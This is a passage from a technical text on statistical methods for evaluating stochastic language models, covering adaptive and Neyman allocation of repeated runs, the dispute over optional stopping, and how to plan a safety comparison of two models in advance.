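2. The product γ(1 − γ) measures the doubt about that prompt. It is largest when γ is 50%, and the sum over all prompts is the variance of the count.
3. For every prompt, the program calculates how much this product would fall on average after one more run.
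4. It runs the prompt with the largest expected reduction, updates the distribution and starts again.

Suppose one prompt has produced five safe answers and another has produced two safe answers and three failures. With a uniform prior and a 90% threshold, the probability γ that the pass rate is below the threshold is 53% for the first prompt and 99.9% for the second. Another run of the first prompt would reduce its γ(1 − γ) from 0.249 to about 0.232 on average. Another run of the second would change almost nothing, because its pass rate is almost certainly below the threshold.

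Kher and colleagues replayed stored answers 1,000 times to compare this method with running all prompts equally often. On two agent benchmarks (15 household tasks from ALFWorld and 27 web-search questions from GAIA), the method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs to reach the same accuracy. On GAIA, it took about eight runs per question instead of 14.

These savings depend on what counts as the right answer. Kher and colleagues measured accuracy against the posterior from all 20 stored runs per task, and equal allocation had at least three times the error of the adaptive method after ten runs per task. When they instead counted the tasks whose observed pass rate exceeded the threshold, equal allocation had 2% more error than the adaptive method on ALFWorld and 11% more on GAIA. That count is noisy with 20 runs per task, so the main result shows how quickly the adaptive method approaches the answer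 from all 20 runs.

On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, the method had almost no advantage. The tested model, GPT-4o mini, refused most of the requests nearly every time, and the threshold was a 95% refusal rate. With a uniform prior, it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a request exceeds this threshold. Nearly every request therefore needed many runs, and there was little to gain from choosing one over another. At thresholds of 80% or lower, a few runs are enough to classify the requests that the model almost always refuses, and the method saved 54% to 84%. It is therefore most useful when a few prompts are much harder to classify than the rest.

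To compare two models, Kher and colleagues choose the prompt with the largest combined reduction and run both models on it. In a simulation with 50 prompts and 25 runs per model, this identified the better model 84% of the time, compared with 73% for equal allocation. Choosing prompts separately for each model raised this to 92%, but it rarely gave both models the same runs, so the evaluator would lose the simple paired comparison.

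### Neyman allocation

A simpler approach adjusts the number of repetitions only once. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, describe a two-step version for questions with several possible wordings. The evaluator first runs every question a few times and estimates the standard deviation of its results, s_i. The remaining budget of B runs is then divided in proportion to these estimates:

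runs for question i = B × s_i / (sum of all s_j).

Neyman allocation gives each prompt a number of runs proportional to the standard deviation of its results. Prompts with failure rates of 50%, 10% and 1% have standard deviations of about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so they get runs in the ratio 5:3:1. If the evaluator knew these rates in advance, this split would reduce the variance of the estimated average failure rate by 23% compared with equal numbers of runs.

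Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, tested the approach with six Qwen models on 18 groups of benchmark tasks. Perfect knowledge of every task's success rate would have reduced the variance by about 60%. With estimates from a first round, the plain method reduced it by only 5.7% to 8.5%, even when they chose the best first-round size in hindsight. The main problem is that a task with only successes or only failures in the first round appears to have no noise, so it gets almost no further runs.

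Deciding whether to collect more data based on early results can hide failures. Suppose a prompt fails 10% of the time, and an evaluator runs it five times, then five more only if the first round contains a failure. There is a 59% chance that the first round contains no failures, in which case the evaluator stops and records a rate of zero. If the evaluator pools the results whenever there is a second round, the recorded rate will average only 7%. Shen and colleagues avoid this bias by giving every task at least one new run in the second round and combining the two rounds' averages with weights fixed in advance.

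Better estimates of the noise also help. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which divides human checks among groups of model outputs, adds half a success and half a failure to each group's first-round results so that no group appears noise-free. Shen and colleagues use a hierarchical model that shares information between tasks. Their method reduced the variance by 12.8% with an average of eight runs per task and by 33.6% with 64, but increased it by 2.4% in the worst case.

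However, the adaptive method has to wait for the first round to finish, which takes time. With eight runs per task, even a version designed to reduce the wait took longer than reaching about the same precision by running every task more often. The adaptive method became faster only at 16 runs per task.

These gains apply to estimates of a model's score on the exact prompts in a benchmark. In the running example, if Model A's failure rates follow a beta distribution, a perfect allocation of repetitions would reduce the variance from answer noise in its average score by 58%. But with an average of ten repetitions per prompt, answer noise makes up only a ninth of the variance in estimates for the wider population of prompts, so the total variance would fall by about 6%.

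Giving one model more runs than the other helps even less. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) calculates that when one group's standard deviation is twice the other's, splitting the sample equally gives only 11% more variance than the best split. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) also finds little advantage when the variances are similar. For Models A and B, the excess variance from an equal split is 1.6% of the answer noise.

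### The dispute over optional stopping

Stopping because a result looks favourable is riskier than stopping because an interval is narrow. Suppose the evaluator plans to run 314 prompts, checks the results after every 20% of them, and stops as soon as the 95% interval for the difference between the models excludes zero. If the models are equally safe, each check adds another chance of a false positive.

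| Equally spaced checks | Probability of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

With no maximum number of prompts, an evaluator who keeps checking will eventually announce a difference between two equally safe models.

Early stopping also exaggerates real differences, as a small pilot does. If B is truly 5 points safer, 24% of evaluations would stop in B's favour at the first check, after 63 prompts. Their estimates would average 10.1 points, about twice the true improvement.

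Bayesians reply that the posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so the reason for stopping makes no difference. Pilditch relies on this argument, known as the stopping rule principle, and Kher and colleagues make a similar claim for choosing prompts in response to earlier results. Suppose the true differences between models follow the developer's prior, N(0.05, 0.03²). If the evaluator stops and announces that B is safer whenever the posterior probability of this reaches 97.5%, at least 97.5% of those announcements will be right, however often the evaluator checks. Shrinkage towards the prior also corrects, on average, for the exaggerated differences that early stopping produces. For example, it reduces an estimate of 10.1 points after 63 prompts to 6.8.

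Both sides' calculations are correct. The Bayesian guarantee is an average over all differences in the prior, while the false-alarm rate applies when the two models are equally safe. In that case, an evaluator using the developer's prior and the 97.5% rule would have a 15% chance of wrongly announcing that B is safer after just the first 63 prompts. Even with a flat prior, five checks would still lead the evaluator to wrongly favour B about 7% of the time instead of 2.5%.

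A regulator who doubts the developer's prior therefore has good reason to ask for the false-alarm rate. The principle also assumes a prior that doesn't depend on the data. Pilditch acknowledges that optstop's calculation for single prompts violates this assumption, although its group-level model satisfies it.

Stopping once the interval is narrow enough causes less trouble in a paired comparison, because the width depends mainly on V and the number of prompts and hardly on which model is ahead. For a single failure rate near zero, the width does depend on the result. A lucky run of safe answers narrows the interval and ends the test early, so the evaluations that stop first tend to underestimate the risk.

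The evaluator can restore the 5% false-alarm rate by using a stricter cut-off. With five equally spaced checks, the cut-off is 2.41 standard errors at each check instead of 1.96. To keep 80% power for a 5-point difference, the maximum number of prompts rises from 314 to about 386. If the true difference is 5 points, the evaluation will stop after about 250 prompts on average, but if the models are equally safe, it will usually use all 386.

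### What to decide before the first run

A stopping rule still needs a maximum budget, because some evaluations will not stop early. The power and assurance calculations supply this maximum. If the developer can't afford it, the evaluation may end without an answer, and it is better to know that before spending the money.

The plan also needs a minimum number of prompts. In one of Pilditch's settings, optstop would have stopped after running 54 of 200 prompts once each. If a safety benchmark of that size had ten equally large harm categories, 54 prompts in random order would include only about five from each. If the file listed the prompts by category, the first 54 would cover only three categories. Inspect doesn't shuffle prompts by default, so the evaluator has to turn shuffling on, and setting a minimum for each category is safer still.

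The evaluator should write down the whole stopping rule in advance, including when the checks happen, the type of interval, the cut-off and what happens when the budget runs out. The evaluator can then test the rule with the simulation method from the previous section, by adding the checks to each simulated evaluation and measuring the false-alarm rate, the average cost and how much the estimate is exaggerated when the evaluation stops.

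For Models A and B, a cautious plan could set the maximum at 733 prompts, which gives 80% assurance, with a single early check after 314. The evaluator stops there only if the observed difference is more than three standard errors from zero, or about 5.4 points. This check raises the false-alarm rate by less than 0.3 percentage points. Under the developer's prior, there is a 46% chance of stopping early in B's favour, which reduces the expected cost at $10 per run from $14,660 to about $10,800. Evaluations that stop early would show an average improvement of 8.0 points when the true average is 7.2, so the evaluator should publish the shrunken estimate with the raw one.
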